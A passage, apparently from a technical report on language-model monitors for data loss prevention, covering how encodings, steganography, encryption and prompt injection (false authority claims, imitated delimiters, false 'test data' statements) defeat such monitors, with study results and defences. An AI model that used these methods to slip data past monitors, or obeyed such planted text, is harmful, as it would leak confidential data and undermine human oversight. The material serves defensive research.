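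*SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (Kim, Cui and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, drawn from malware analysis. It measures how well models find web addresses, IP addresses and file names in 634 malicious scripts without running them. GPT-5.6 Terra found 91.7% of the items that appeared in plain text, 82.4% of those that took one decoding step to recover, 69.9% of those that took two steps of decoding or reassembly, and 19.0% of those that took three or more. A constant loss per step would have left about two-thirds after three steps, so nesting appears to reduce accuracy more than the number of layers alone would suggest. However, the 19.0% figure is based on only 21 items, of which the model found 4.

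The scripts were often enormous and written to be hard to analyse, so an office document with one encoded table should be easier. Still, the general pattern is the same as in DataSIR: models handle one familiar encoding fairly well but lose accuracy when they have to do several exact conversions in a row.

Guard models, small models trained to label text as safe or unsafe, can be far weaker. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard 100 harmful prompts in 19 encodings. Neither guard blocked more than 2 of the 100 in any true cipher. The general-purpose model underlying Llama Guard could not decode 12 of the 19 encodings, and the one underlying WildGuard could not decode 14. When the prompts were written in full-width characters, the broad letter forms used in East Asian typesetting, Llama Guard blocked 85 and WildGuard blocked none. These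 guards look for dangerous requests, not customer data, but the result is a good reason to test the exact model a product uses.

Even a guard that can read the encoded text may fail to flag it. Zhang and colleagues also examined the guards' internal activity while they processed text filled with invisible characters. For 7 or 8 of every 100 harmful prompts, the guard returned "safe" even though a simple classifier could detect the harmful content from that activity. This doesn't prove that the guard could have used the information, but it suggests that some misses come from the decision rather than the decoding. If so, more training on verdicts might help.

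### Decoding before the model reads

A monitor doesn't need a language model to decode Base64. Ordinary software does it exactly and at almost no cost, so a designer should decode first and let the model judge the result. This is normalisation applied to the content of a message, and it works as a loop:

1. The software searches the text for anything that could be encoded, such as a long string that uses only the 64 characters of Base64.
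2. It runs the matching decoder and checks whether the output is readable text or a known type of file.
3. It searches that output for further encoded parts and decodes those too.
4. It stops when nothing changes any more or when it reaches a limit on depth, size or time.
5. It passes the original and decoded versions to the model, with a label showing which is which.

The check in step 2 is necessary because harmless text can look encoded. For example, the word "data" is valid Base64 and decodes to three meaningless bytes. Without the check, the number of versions multiplies. If five decoders each produced output at all four levels, a single string would give 5⁴ = 625 versions.

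The decoding loop needs a limit on depth because a sender can add layers indefinitely. It needs a separate limit on total output because a compressed file of a few kilobytes can expand to fill a server's memory. A product's limit on nested archives may differ from its limit on layers of encoded text, so buyers should ask for the second figure or measure it. When the software hits a limit, it should log the text as not fully decoded so that nobody mistakes it for text with no sensitive data.

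The monitor should also decode text before cutting it into pieces. Base64 represents every three bytes as four characters, so a cut inside a group of four shifts the grouping and turns the rest of the block into nonsense. Decoding also shortens the text. Three layers of Base64 make a text about 2.4 times as long, so a model with a 10,000-character limit could fit only about 4,200 characters of the original if it were still encoded.

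Inserted characters need clean-up rules instead of a decoder. The software can delete invisible characters, convert lookalike letters to standard ones, and remove spaces and punctuation between digits. It can then check whether a possible card number has a valid check digit, a test that one in ten random numbers pass. The software should apply these rules to a copy made for the monitor, because Persian text and many emoji need invisible joining characters to display properly.

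Such rules would help even a model trained for the job. On synthetic data, de Bourcy and colleagues found that OpenAI's Privacy Filter had a recall of 63.1% when unusual spacing broke up the sensitive text, 67.4% when digits were written as words, and 90.7% when symbols were swapped. People also use unusual spacing and spelled-out digits innocently, in phone numbers for example, so both will appear in ordinary traffic.

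The evidence for decoding text before classifying it is encouraging but indirect. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier system, DecipherGuard, that fixed much of a guard model's weakness this way. In the malware benchmark, Kim and colleagues used a fixed software decoder to sort the items they wanted models to find. Of 2,580 items, 858 were in plain text and the decoder could recover another 492. By construction, those 492 include every item in the nested group, where GPT-5.6 Terra found so few. The other 1,230 depended on each script's own logic, and the best model on them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found 46.1%.

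Kim and colleagues also gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, optional decoding tools. Its recall on plain items rose from 67% to 73%, but its recall fell on items that a fixed decoder could recover, partly because the extra steps sometimes left its answer unusable. Decoding software that always runs before the model avoids this problem.

### When a block won't decode

When no decoder produces anything readable, the monitor can still measure how random the block looks, usually by its entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is each character's share of the block and the sum runs over the distinct characters. Ordinary English has about 4 bits per character. A long block of random Base64 approaches 6 bits, the maximum for 64 characters. Hexadecimal uses only 16 characters and can't exceed 4 bits, so a single threshold won't work for both. The monitor has to check which characters a block uses as well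 as how evenly it uses them.

*Broken-Token* (2025) proposes another signal that takes little compute, the average number of characters per token. A model's tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens, usually keeps a common word whole but breaks an unfamiliar string into many short pieces. Ordinary and encoded prompts had clearly different averages for all four tokenisers and all five kinds of obfuscation tested. The *t*-statistics, which measure how certain it is that two averages differ, were all above 380. But a *t*-statistic grows with the number of samples, and it doesn't show how many individual messages a threshold would misclassify.

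A random-looking block is evidence that someone may be hiding data, but photos, compressed files, login tokens and software checksums look much the same. de Bourcy and colleagues list harmless high-entropy strings among Privacy Filter's false positives. In a test on program code, the model found 96.5% of the text belonging to real passwords and keys, but about a quarter of what it flagged was something else. If 50,000 of the example company's million daily requests contained an opaque block, stopping them all would be unworkable, even if they included all 100 leaks. The monitor has to combine this signal with others, such as whether the application normally sends such blocks to that destination.

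### Paraphrase and translation

A paraphrase can keep the meaning of a sentence without keeping any of its words. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) gives the example of "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do". Decoding can't link the two, so the monitor has to interpret the meaning of both and have the information that the first is confidential.

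Language models did better than people at one related task, identifying plagiarism. Wahle's trained models identified plagiarism based on Wikipedia articles with 89.6% accuracy, against 78.4% for human readers. For scientific papers, the models' accuracy was 66.5% and the humans' 55.7%. The lower scores may be the better guide for DLP, since many company secrets are also in technical writing. The models got about a third of the scientific cases wrong, whereas guessing would get half wrong if half the cases were plagiarism.

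Translation raises a similar problem. When a phrase introduced the personal data, Privacy Filter's recall was 95.6% in English but between 71.5% and 82.1% in eleven other languages, including Turkish, Russian and Korean. The model has only 1.5 billion parameters, and larger models generally handle languages better. A multinational company should still measure recall separately for each language its staff use, because an average dominated by English would hide lower recall in other languages.

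Privacy Filter also performed poorly on references across a long text. In one test, an early sentence defined a code word as standing for an account number, and the number itself came much later, next to the code word. Recall fell as the distance between the definition and the number grew.

Reworded text can convey the fact of a merger or the idea behind an invention, but an account number is useless to the recipient unless every digit survives. This limit helps the defender, because someone stealing a customer database will have to encode or encrypt most of it.

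A company can also prepare its documents in advance. *SemTrace* (2026) describes a method that ties a coded pattern of meaning to a protected document and later looks for that pattern in text that a language model produced from it. The method was tested on two sets of reviews of research papers. At a threshold where it detected 100% of the unaltered reviews in one set and 98% in the other, it detected 68% and 92% after a neutral paraphrase, with no false positives. These results are preliminary and come from long reviews, whereas a one-line summary of a secret would have much less room for a pattern.

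### Messages hidden in ordinary wording

Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. In text, the sender chooses the words of an ordinary-looking email or chatbot reply according to a private rule, which the recipient uses to recover the message. Language models can write such text fluently. Wahle's thesis includes a study of a model that secretly leaks private data this way, so the sender could be a compromised AI tool whose user suspects nothing.

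Tailor and colleagues had three models hide short messages in 7,200 replies to everyday requests. They checked each reply with fixed software and also asked a model to read the message back. In 168 replies, the software could reconstruct the message but the reading model could not. In 706 replies, the software found the message in a pattern that the instructions hadn't specified, which is a problem for anyone hoping to search for known patterns. The researchers discovered some of these patterns only by looking through the replies afterwards, and they caution that a message may still be present when the software finds none of the patterns it can check for.

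Models also varied widely in their ability to decode the messages. Given the same 158 texts and the decoding rule, Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4 mini 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 only one. A DLP monitor would have to do this without the rule and without knowing that a message exists. It might notice that an email is oddly phrased, which would help somewhat, but many harmless emails are oddly phrased too.

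Another approach is to rewrite outgoing text before releasing it, to remove any code in the choice of words. This would destroy many hidden messages, but it changes what employees wrote, which few companies could accept for contracts or customer emails. Rewriting would also be unreliable against messages carried by the meaning. Most of the patterns in *SemTrace*, which serve a legitimate purpose, survived a neutral paraphrase, and there is no obvious reason why a smuggler's patterns couldn't survive one too.

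### The limit set by a shared key

Encryption is the extreme case of this problem. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation*, Morales, Pastrana and Tapiador (2026) hid an IP address in each of 336 JavaScript programs, using 12 increasingly difficult methods, and asked five models to find it. Four of the models found the address every time when it was in Base64. When it was encrypted, detection fell almost to zero for all five, even though the key and the decryption routine were in the same file.

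That failure may not last. Most of the models dated from 2024, and the prompt limited them to a short answer in a fixed format, so they could not write out their working. A stronger model that can write out its steps or run a decoder should often recover the address when the key is present. Morales and colleagues included the keys because recovering the address without them would have been intractable, and it will remain so even for models that read better.

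The argument is clearest for the one-time pad. The sender combines the message *M* with a random secret key *K* of the same length to get the encrypted text *C* = *M* ⊕ *K*, where ⊕ (exclusive or) compares the two bit by bit and writes 1 wherever they differ. The recipient applies the same key again to get *M* back. For every possible message of that length, exactly one key would have produced *C*, and all the keys were equally likely. An encrypted "merge" could just as well be an encrypted "lunch". The content of *C* therefore gives the monitor no information about which word the sender wrote, whatever model the monitor uses.

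Without the key, a monitor can't read data encrypted with an everyday cipher such as AES. The keys are short enough that someone could in theory try them all, but in practice there are far too many.

A monitor may still notice that *C* looks random. A careful sender can use the secret key to choose among ordinary-looking messages instead, which combines encryption with steganography. How well any detector can then perform depends on how closely the altered traffic imitates normal traffic:

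recall − false positive rate ≤ *D*

Here *D* is the total variation distance between the two kinds of traffic, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any set of messages. If the imitation is perfect, *D* is 0 and the monitor catches hidden messages no more often than it flags harmless ones. If *D* is 0.05 and the company accepts a false positive rate of 0.1%, or about 1,000 false alarms a day, the monitor can catch at most 5.1% of hidden messages. Perfect imitation is difficult and leaves little room for data, so this bound is most worrying for small secrets.

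A recipient can have an advantage over the monitor even without a key. Zhang and colleagues describe work by Fairoze and others showing that no filter that runs much faster than the model it protects can separate every malicious prompt from harmless ones. Fairoze's group built prompts that the larger model could read but the filter lacked the resources to decipher, and these prompts defeated four production systems and fourteen openly available guard models. A DLP monitor that spends a fraction of a second on each request is in a similar position to the filter, because the recipient can spend hours on one message.

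The monitor can still judge whether unreadable traffic is normal for this sender, application and destination. An encrypted backup sent to the company's usual provider at 2 a.m. is routine, but the same file sent from a salesperson's laptop to an unknown server is unusual. The company can also make unreadable traffic rarer by allowing encrypted files only to approved destinations, or only under keys it holds. Any other encrypted file then breaks a rule that the monitor can enforce without reading the file.

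## How text in the traffic can change the monitor's verdict

A monitor that makes more traffic readable also passes more of the sender's text to the model, and some of that text may be there only to influence the verdict. For example, a decoder that restores a customer list from Base64 will also restore an instruction addressed to the model.

### What the sender writes

In a typical upload, the sender writes the prompt and the attached file's name, contents and metadata, such as its title and author. The browser adds technical fields, including the user agent, which identifies the browser, but malware can put anything in these fields. The sender can therefore write everything except what the proxy observes for itself, such as which laptop made the connection and which server it went to.

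A designer can leave some of these fields out of the monitor's input. The user agent, for example, does little to help a model find customer data. The body of the request has to stay because it contains the evidence. If someone puts an instruction between two rows of a customer list, the monitor still has to read the rows, and it can't remove the instruction without first recognising it.

Removing text wholesale can also make detection worse. In *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) stripped the comments from program code before asking models to look for security flaws. Weaker models found fewer flaws without the comments, because these had given them helpful context.

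Limits on field length give less protection than they seem to. LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* describes how a consultant at the security company planted text in failed Windows logins. The documentation limited usernames to 20 characters, but the consultant entered 120 characters as the username and another 120 as the domain, and Windows logged all 240. A document attached to a chatbot prompt can hold far more text.

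Planted text still has to survive any processing between the sender and the model. In *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference, Seymour catalogued which attacker-written fields survive a company's real security logging system, then tested whether text in each one could steer the AI agents that read the logs. A DLP team could similarly put a harmless marker in every field of a test request and check which markers reach the model.

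### Four kinds of injected text

The best-known kind of prompt injection is an open command to the model to ignore its instructions and return a particular verdict. It is probably also the easiest to recognise, since ordinary business documents rarely contain text addressed to the software that reads them.

A false claim of authority makes the request appear to come from someone entitled to make it. An attacker might pose as the security team and write above a customer list that the file is already cleared for release. The model can't check who wrote the line, and company documents contain many genuine approvals.

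The program that assembles the model's input marks where the traffic begins and ends, often with tags. A sender can imitate this formatting by writing something that looks like the closing tag, followed by something that looks like a finished verdict. Schneier on Security's *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes researchers who call the roles in a model's input, such as user and tool, "human-controlled switches in an otherwise continuous system". A convincing imitation can therefore have some of the effect of a real tag or verdict.

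A false statement of fact can change the verdict even though it contains no request. For example, the sender might describe the customer list as invented data for a software test. A model that treats this description as true will allow the upload, even if it follows its own instructions perfectly.

Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, separate false statements from other kinds of injected text by their effect on the reader, who believes a claim but obeys an instruction. The distinction can depend on who is reading, since a person who reads that someone has verified a file as irrelevant will take this as a claim to check, but a model may treat it as an order. Breitinger and colleagues also note that current defences mostly try to isolate or detect instructions, and a plain false statement contains none for them to find.

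### Injected text in security logs

The most detailed measurements come from security operations centres, the teams that watch a company's systems for attacks. These teams increasingly use language models to read logs, which record details such as the web addresses people requested and the usernames they tried. During an attack, many of these entries contain text that the attacker wrote.

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Rohan Pandey and Archit Bhujang tested gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on synthetic logs. Each test condition had 200 logs, of which 120 recorded an attack and 80 were harmless. The researchers injected text into one randomly chosen attacker-written field in each attack log. They tested three tasks (classifying each log, summarising it, or recommending a response) with four kinds of injection and four levels of defence, for a total of 48 conditions.

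At the lowest level of defence, the model received the log with no warning. At the second, the program put each field inside tags and told the model the contents were untrusted data. The third added a filter that replaced suspicious phrases. The fourth kept the tags but dropped the filter, and limited the model's output to a few fixed answers.

The table shows the share of attack logs for which the injection succeeded. In classification, an injection succeeded if the model labelled the attack benign. In summaries, it succeeded if the model accepted the injected instruction, left out the attack, or concluded that the activity was benign.

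| Task and kind of injection | No defence | Tags | Tags and filter | Tags and fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify: open command | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Classify: false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classify: imitated formatting | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summarise: open command | 7% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Summarise: false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summarise: imitated formatting | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |

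Undisguised commands never changed a classification. Commands labelled as Base64 also failed in every task, but Pandey and Bhujang did not actually encode them, so the result is weak evidence about real encodings. Even if the commands were encoded, a DLP monitor that decodes traffic first would show the model the plain text.

False authority was much more effective. Without a defence, it got 82 of the 120 attack logs (68%) labelled benign. The tags and warning cut this to 15%, but fixed answers raised it again to 33%. The margin of error is roughly 7 to 9 percentage points either way, so the increase is probably real. The researchers suggest that when the model has to choose between two labels, its deference to the supposed administrator leads it to label more attacks benign. They did not test this explanation, and their description of the method lists three labels, not two. If they are right,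 a monitor that can send doubtful traffic for review should resist false authority better than one that can only allow or block.

Averaged over all tasks, fixed answers were the best defence. Injections succeeded 11.8% of the time, compared with 17.3% for tags alone and 26.6% for no defence. In classification, the task closest to a DLP verdict, tags alone did better than fixed answers, with injections succeeding 8% of the time compared with 12%. Nearly all of that difference came from injections that claimed false authority.

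Summaries were the weakest point. Without a defence, imitated formatting spoiled 96% of them, including one that described an obvious attack on a database as routine application traffic. The spoiled summaries left the attack out or played it down, but almost none contained an explicit benign label, so a check for that label would have missed nearly all of them. A DLP monitor has the same weakness if its model writes summaries for human reviewers, even when its verdicts are reliable.

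In the third task, recommending a response, injections against the undefended model succeeded about as often on average as in classification. Injections that claimed false authority succeeded 34% of the time, and those that imitated formatting succeeded 39% of the time. In each success, the model advised taking no action against a real attack.

Pandey and Bhujang also wrote a simple program to predict the model's behaviour from earlier published results. It predicted that open commands would succeed in 92% of undefended classifications, but they succeeded in none. A monitor could therefore pass a test suite built from well-known open commands and still fail against false authority.

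### Open commands and other models

Results from one small model can't establish a general ranking, but open commands were also the least successful type of injection in a larger comparison. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) asked five models to turn industrial documents, such as suppliers' safety sheets, into standard forms, and ran 3,000 trials with injected text. Requests to override the original instructions succeeded least often, in 47.7% of trials, and requests to falsify a particular fact succeeded most often in every task.

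GPT-4o complied with 30% of the override requests and 100% of the falsification requests. Claude Sonnet, which the paper calls version 4.6 in one place and 5 in another, complied with 0% and 45%. The other three models, all small and openly available, complied with most kinds of request more than 83% of the time. Watson and colleagues suggest that falsification works because models are routinely told to correct details. The falsification attempts were still requests, so the study doesn't measure the effect of a false statement on its own.

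An injection can backfire. In *The Injection Paradox*, a study of product recommendations, Claude Opus 4.6 put one brand among its top two choices 54% of the time when there was no injection. After the researchers injected text into one of four documents about the brand, the model did so in none of 50 trials. If a DLP model reacts the same way, a clumsy command will make it more likely to block the upload.

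### Why reported success rates differ so much

Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, reported much higher success rates than Pandey and Bhujang. Their benchmark, LogInject, has 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 are adversarial. Under baseline conditions, attacks on three production models succeeded 83.4% of the time on average, and up to 88.2%. Some attacks split instructions across several log entries, so that a filter checking one entry at a time would never find a complete instruction. These attacks succeeded 76.4% of the time. When input filters, stronger prompts and output checks were combined, 8.4% of attacks still succeeded.

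The gap between 83.4% and Pandey and Bhujang's undefended average of 26.6% is partly due to differences in what each study counted. Karanjai and colleagues included four aims: hiding activity, creating false alarms, extracting information and taking over the output. Only hiding activity closely resembles getting a DLP monitor to allow a prohibited upload. Pandey and Bhujang's average includes two kinds of injection that almost always failed. Two more successful kinds, false authority and imitated formatting, average about 50% across their three tasks.

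The choice of model can matter more than any other factor. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) gave eight models the same cloud logs with planted commands, along with tools that could run commands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued a planted command word for word, while Llama 3.3 70B did so in 86.2% of trials. When Shah used the operator's prompt to tell the models to investigate but not fix anything, Llama's rate fell to 30.0% and GPT-4o's fell from 52.5% to zero. A DLP monitor that only returns a verdict is closer to this investigate-only setting, though its verdict can still be wrong.

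Shah's results also show why a test needs a comparison without any injection. Llama issued dangerous commands in 44% of trials on harmless logs, so injection did not cause all of its dangerous commands. Similarly, a DLP monitor may miss a document that it would have missed without the injection, and a tester who lacks this comparison would wrongly count the miss as a successful injection.

Recognising an injection and resisting it are different abilities. Claude Opus 4.6 identified 80% of the injections in Shah's main test but still issued the planted command in 8.8% of trials. In five attempts at each, GPT-4o always resisted one blatant override but always obeyed a command that cited an invented company procedure. An insider who knows the company's real procedures could probably write a more convincing command.

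Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* reports another average, 16.1%, from 2,250 runs in which five openly available models summarised security logs under nine conditions. The averages range from 16% to 83% for broadly similar attacks, so none of them is a usable estimate for a particular DLP product, and they are more useful for deciding what to test.

### Tests on log-reading assistants

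The LevelBlue consultant set up three simple assistants, each with a different model, to summarise a web server log, a remote-login log and a Windows login record. An attacker-written field contained instructions to replace the connection's source address with a false one and not to mention the change. All three summaries gave the reader the false address.

In the Windows test, the summary also wrongly named a payroll computer and included advice to review the false address for malicious activity. An attacker could use this to misdirect investigators. The assistants in these demonstrations had very short instructions and no apparent defences, and the consultant did not report how often the injections failed.

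A DLP reviewer could be misled in the same way about where an upload was going. The review screen should therefore take the sender and destination from the proxy's records and never from the model's summary.

### False statements and claims the model can't check

Breitinger and colleagues studied a setting in which a suspect controls the evidence. They prepared a disk image, a copy of a drive, containing two photographs of rhinoceroses and a text note. They wrote the note to look like the output of an image classifier, identified the animals in it as triceratopses, and instructed the reader to disregard the rhinoceros label. When the researchers asked the model gemma-4-12b whether any pictures were classified as rhinos, it answered that there were none and cited the note.

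The model could read the note but could not view the photographs. When the researchers gave it an image-viewing tool, it reported that the note contradicted the photographs. In two further demonstrations, planted notes led the model to write a false error report on the examiner's computer and to contact an outside address. The model contacted the address even after identifying the note as a possible attack.

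These were single runs with a small model. In wider testing, Breitinger and colleagues found that the notes misled larger models less often. The rhinoceros note also combined a false statement with an instruction, so the experiment can't show which one changed the answer.

The researchers cite contrary evidence from Thornton, who inserted false comments into 100 samples of flawed code, some claiming that a security team had already audited it. Across eight models, the share of flaws detected changed by between −5 and +4 percentage points, and no change was statistically significant. Comments with invented reviewers, sign-offs or references to real security standards were no more effective than simpler ones.

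Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues ran two code review experiments in *Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review* (2026). In the first, they told four models in the review prompt that the code had no bugs, and detection fell by 16 to 93 percentage points. That statement came from the operator's side, so it doesn't count as an injection, but the result shows how strongly an expectation can affect a verdict.

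In their second experiment, Mitropoulos and colleagues reintroduced known flaws and described the changes as security improvements or urgent fixes. The attack succeeded against GitHub Copilot in 35% of cases, with one attempt each. Against Claude Code, the attacker could revise the description using the reviewer's feedback, and the attack succeeded in 88% of cases. The two products work differently, so the chance to retry may not explain the whole gap. *ALIBI* (2026) likewise found that comments adapted to a particular detector consistently suppressed reports that the detector had previously got right. In one case, a panel of model-based reviewers accepted a comment's claim that a value could never be missing and overruled the reviewer that had correctly objected.

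Thornton wrote the comments in advance and did not adapt them to any model, which probably explains much of the disagreement. A fixed false comment seems to have little effect on a capable code reviewer, but one that the attacker keeps revising can be very effective. An insider who receives a notice whenever an upload is flagged can make such revisions.

Thornton offers another explanation that matters for DLP. The model can check a comment against the code, where a security flaw is visible whatever the comment claims. The rhinoceros experiment fits this explanation, because the false note failed once the model could see the photographs.

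A DLP monitor can check some of a sender's claims more easily than others. If the sender says a spreadsheet contains no card numbers, sixteen digits with a valid check digit are good evidence that the claim is false. If the sender says the customers are fictional, the file itself may contain nothing to contradict this, though exact data match could find the same rows in the real customer table. A claim that the company announced its merger this morning is even harder to check, because the monitor would need current information from outside the message. False claims are therefore most dangerous when whether something is secret depends on context, which is also when companies need a language model to detect it.

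A sender may be able to get past the monitor by making a file very large, without persuading the model. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception*, a study of malicious scripts with misleading comments, found that file size mattered more than wording. For files over 3 MB, detection dropped to between 12% and 18% whatever the comments said. Some files were too long for the model, and others contained a few malicious lines that were hard to find in a large amount of harmless code. A monitor could similarly miss a few confidential paragraphs in a very long document.

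### From incoming logs to outgoing documents

In the log studies, open commands worked poorly and false authority worked better. That pattern will probably carry over to DLP, but the percentages won't, because outgoing documents differ from logs in several ways, most of which help the sender.

An employee who uploads a document can write all of its text, while an outsider who attacks a web server can write only a few fields of a log entry, with trusted software writing the rest. The employee also knows the names of the security staff, the wording of real approvals and the titles of current projects, so a false claim of authority can be much more specific than the generic ones in Pandey and Bhujang's test.

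Splitting a long document into pieces gives the defender some protection. The 120,000-character contract in the earlier example needed 14 overlapping pieces, each with its own verdict. The model would see a false approval written on the first page only when it judged the first piece. If the monitor blocks a document when any piece looks prohibited, the other 13 pieces can still trigger a block. However, the model also judges those 13 pieces without legitimate context from the first page, such as a true statement that the contract is already public.

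Splitting an instruction across messages works only if the monitor's model reads those messages together. A monitor that judges each request separately is safe from this attack, but it also can't detect a customer list sent a few rows at a time. Keeping the history of a chat session lets the monitor catch the list, but also exposes it to split instructions.

The danger of injection comes from insiders, malware and hijacked AI agents. Careless employees don't write injections, although an old approval or a "test data" label in their documents may have a similar effect by accident. A monitor's overall results can hide the danger. Suppose the monitor catches 99% of the example company's 100 daily prohibited transfers, one of which comes from an insider. If injected text suppresses 68% of the verdicts that would have stopped the insider's transfer, the chance of catching it falls from 99% to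 about 32%, but recall across all 100 transfers falls only to 98.3%.

### The nearest thing to a DLP test

Apparently no one has published a test of how well a commercial DLP product resists prompt injection. The closest work is *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026), which describes an experimental monitor that checks programmers' prompts before they reach a coding assistant. The monitor uses a 20-billion-parameter model and a 106-line policy in plain language. The policy instructs the model to treat each prompt only as content to classify and never to follow instructions inside it.

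In the final test of 927 synthetic prompts, the monitor stopped 355 of the 368 it should have stopped, or 96.5%, and wrongly blocked 3.0% of the harmless ones. Only two of the 13 misses were injections, both of them encoded attempts to override the policy. With the same policy, Llama 3.1 8B stopped 64.1%, so the result depends heavily on the model.

The test does not show how well the monitor blocks confidential data when the prompt also contains an injection. Park and colleagues made injection its own prohibited category, so the monitor succeeded whenever it flagged the attempt, whether or not the prompt contained confidential data. Their full set of 2,000 prompts includes 272 injections, but only about 5% of all prompts belong to more than one category, so few can have combined an injection with a real password or customer record. Measuring the effect of an injection would require adding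 injected text to prompts that the monitor already blocks for their data and counting how many then get through.

Prohibiting injection attempts is still sensible, because an attempt is suspicious even when it fails. But the prohibition won't help much against a false statement, which doesn't look like an attempt. The monitor's policy allows values that are obviously synthetic, so a dishonest sender only has to claim that real values are synthetic. Park and colleagues partly anticipated this with a rule that the model must judge credentials by their format even if the prompt describes them as test data. The rule works for passwords and keys, which have recognisable formats, but not for a description of an unannounced merger, which doesn't have one. The researchers did not test the monitor against deliberate attacks, and they concede that a motivated attacker who knew the policy's structure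 might get past it.

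## Keeping traffic content separate from instructions

The easiest defence against injected text is to change how the program presents the traffic to the model. Other defences retrain the model, restrict its output, or add software that checks the traffic separately. All of these defences can make injection harder, but each has known failures, so a designer will usually need several.

### Marking the untrusted text

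Spotlighting means marking untrusted text so a model can tell it apart from its instructions. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions. Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the document and tells the model never to obey anything between them. Datamarking puts a special character between all the words, so even a fragment from the middle of a long file carries the mark. Encoding converts the whole document to a format such as Base64, which a capable model can read but which looks nothing like the operator's instructions.

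The Microsoft researchers tested these defences on 1,000 synthetic documents that told the model to drop its task and reply with a single keyword. Without a defence, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time when GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents. Delimiters halved that rate, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. But the models are now old, and the attack was an undisguised command. In Pandey and Bhujang's log tests, commands of this kind never changed a classification, even without a defence.

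Delimiters are weak because a sender can imitate them. For datamarking, Hines and colleagues suggest a character from a range that Unicode reserves for private use. Ordinary text doesn't contain it, so the program can safely delete any copies before adding its own. A designer who prefers delimiters could make them harder to imitate by generating a new random marker for every request.

Datamarking and encoding also change the text the monitor checks. Datamarking did not lower scores on four standard language tests, but none of them involved finding customer data. Unusual spacing cut the recall of OpenAI's Privacy Filter to 63%, so the character that datamarking puts between words could also lower a small DLP model's recall. Encoding is a worse fit because it would undo the decoding that made the traffic readable. GPT-3.5 Turbo performed much worse on encoded text, although GPT-4 could mostly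 handle it. A DLP team should measure recall with and without the marks before adopting either method.

Delimiters did little in a more recent test. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) tested them on AI agents doing simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks, with 512 attacks per model in each condition. Adding delimiters raised the attack success rate from 10.0% to 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini, left it at 7.2% for DeepSeek-V3, and lowered it from 1.8% to 0.2% for Llama 3.3. GPT-5-mini resisted every attack with or without delimiters. The increase for GPT-4o-mini is small enough to be chance, so the test is better evidence that delimiters are unreliable than that they do harm.

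The position of a warning may matter more than marking the untrusted text, as spotlighting does. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested four prompt changes against attacks that tried to make Gemini 2.0 send a user's passport number to an outsider. Spotlighting and two other changes helped only marginally. A warning not to expose private information, placed after the untrusted text, worked much better, and the researchers think its position was the main reason. In one scenario it held the strongest attack's success rate to 10.8%, even after the attacker adapted to it. A DLP monitor's prompt can repeat the question after the traffic with almost no extra computation.

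None of this helps much against a false statement in the traffic. *PARSE* (2026) points out that spotlighting gives the model no signal when injected text imitates the document's own content. For example, a false note saying that a customer list is invented test data sits inside the same marks as the list, and the model is supposed to treat both as evidence.

### Training the model to ignore instructions in data

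Developers also train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the operator's instructions outrank the user's, and both outrank anything in a retrieved document. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) introduced a training dataset for this purpose. In a DLP monitor, all traffic belongs at the lowest level, even text that an employee typed.

Shi and colleagues describe how Google trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore prompt injections. The researchers generated varied conversations in which a model used tools and had access to private data, then used automated attacks to produce many thousands of successful injections. For each injection, they generated a response that ignored it and completed the user's task, and they trained the model on these responses. They also used reinforcement learning.

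The table shows how often three kinds of attack succeeded before and after this training. In each case, the attacker could adapt the injection to the model.

| Attack method | Email tool: Gemini 2.0 | Email tool: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar tool: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar tool: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (ordinary language) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic (ordinary language) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
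| Beam Search (random-looking text) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average drop was 47 percentage points, but training almost eliminated the random-looking attacks and did much less against those in ordinary language. The 94.6% is for the calendar tool, which the researchers had left out of the training data. A model trained to resist injections while using an email tool may therefore be less resistant when giving a DLP verdict. Combining training with the warning after the untrusted text lowered the 94.6% to 6.2%.

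Shi and colleagues also ran 1,799 prompts containing attacks written for Gemini 2.0. These attacks succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. The researchers note that, without the adaptive attacks, they would have thought Gemini 2.5 much safer than it was.

Results for newer models also depend on the setting. VentureBeat reported figures that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. If attempts were independent, that chance would reach 86% after only ten, so some targets must have been much harder to break than others. Anthropic later reported that Claude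 Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside benchmark for prompt injection. These tests measure whether an agent takes a harmful action, so a good score doesn't guarantee that the model will give the right DLP verdict.

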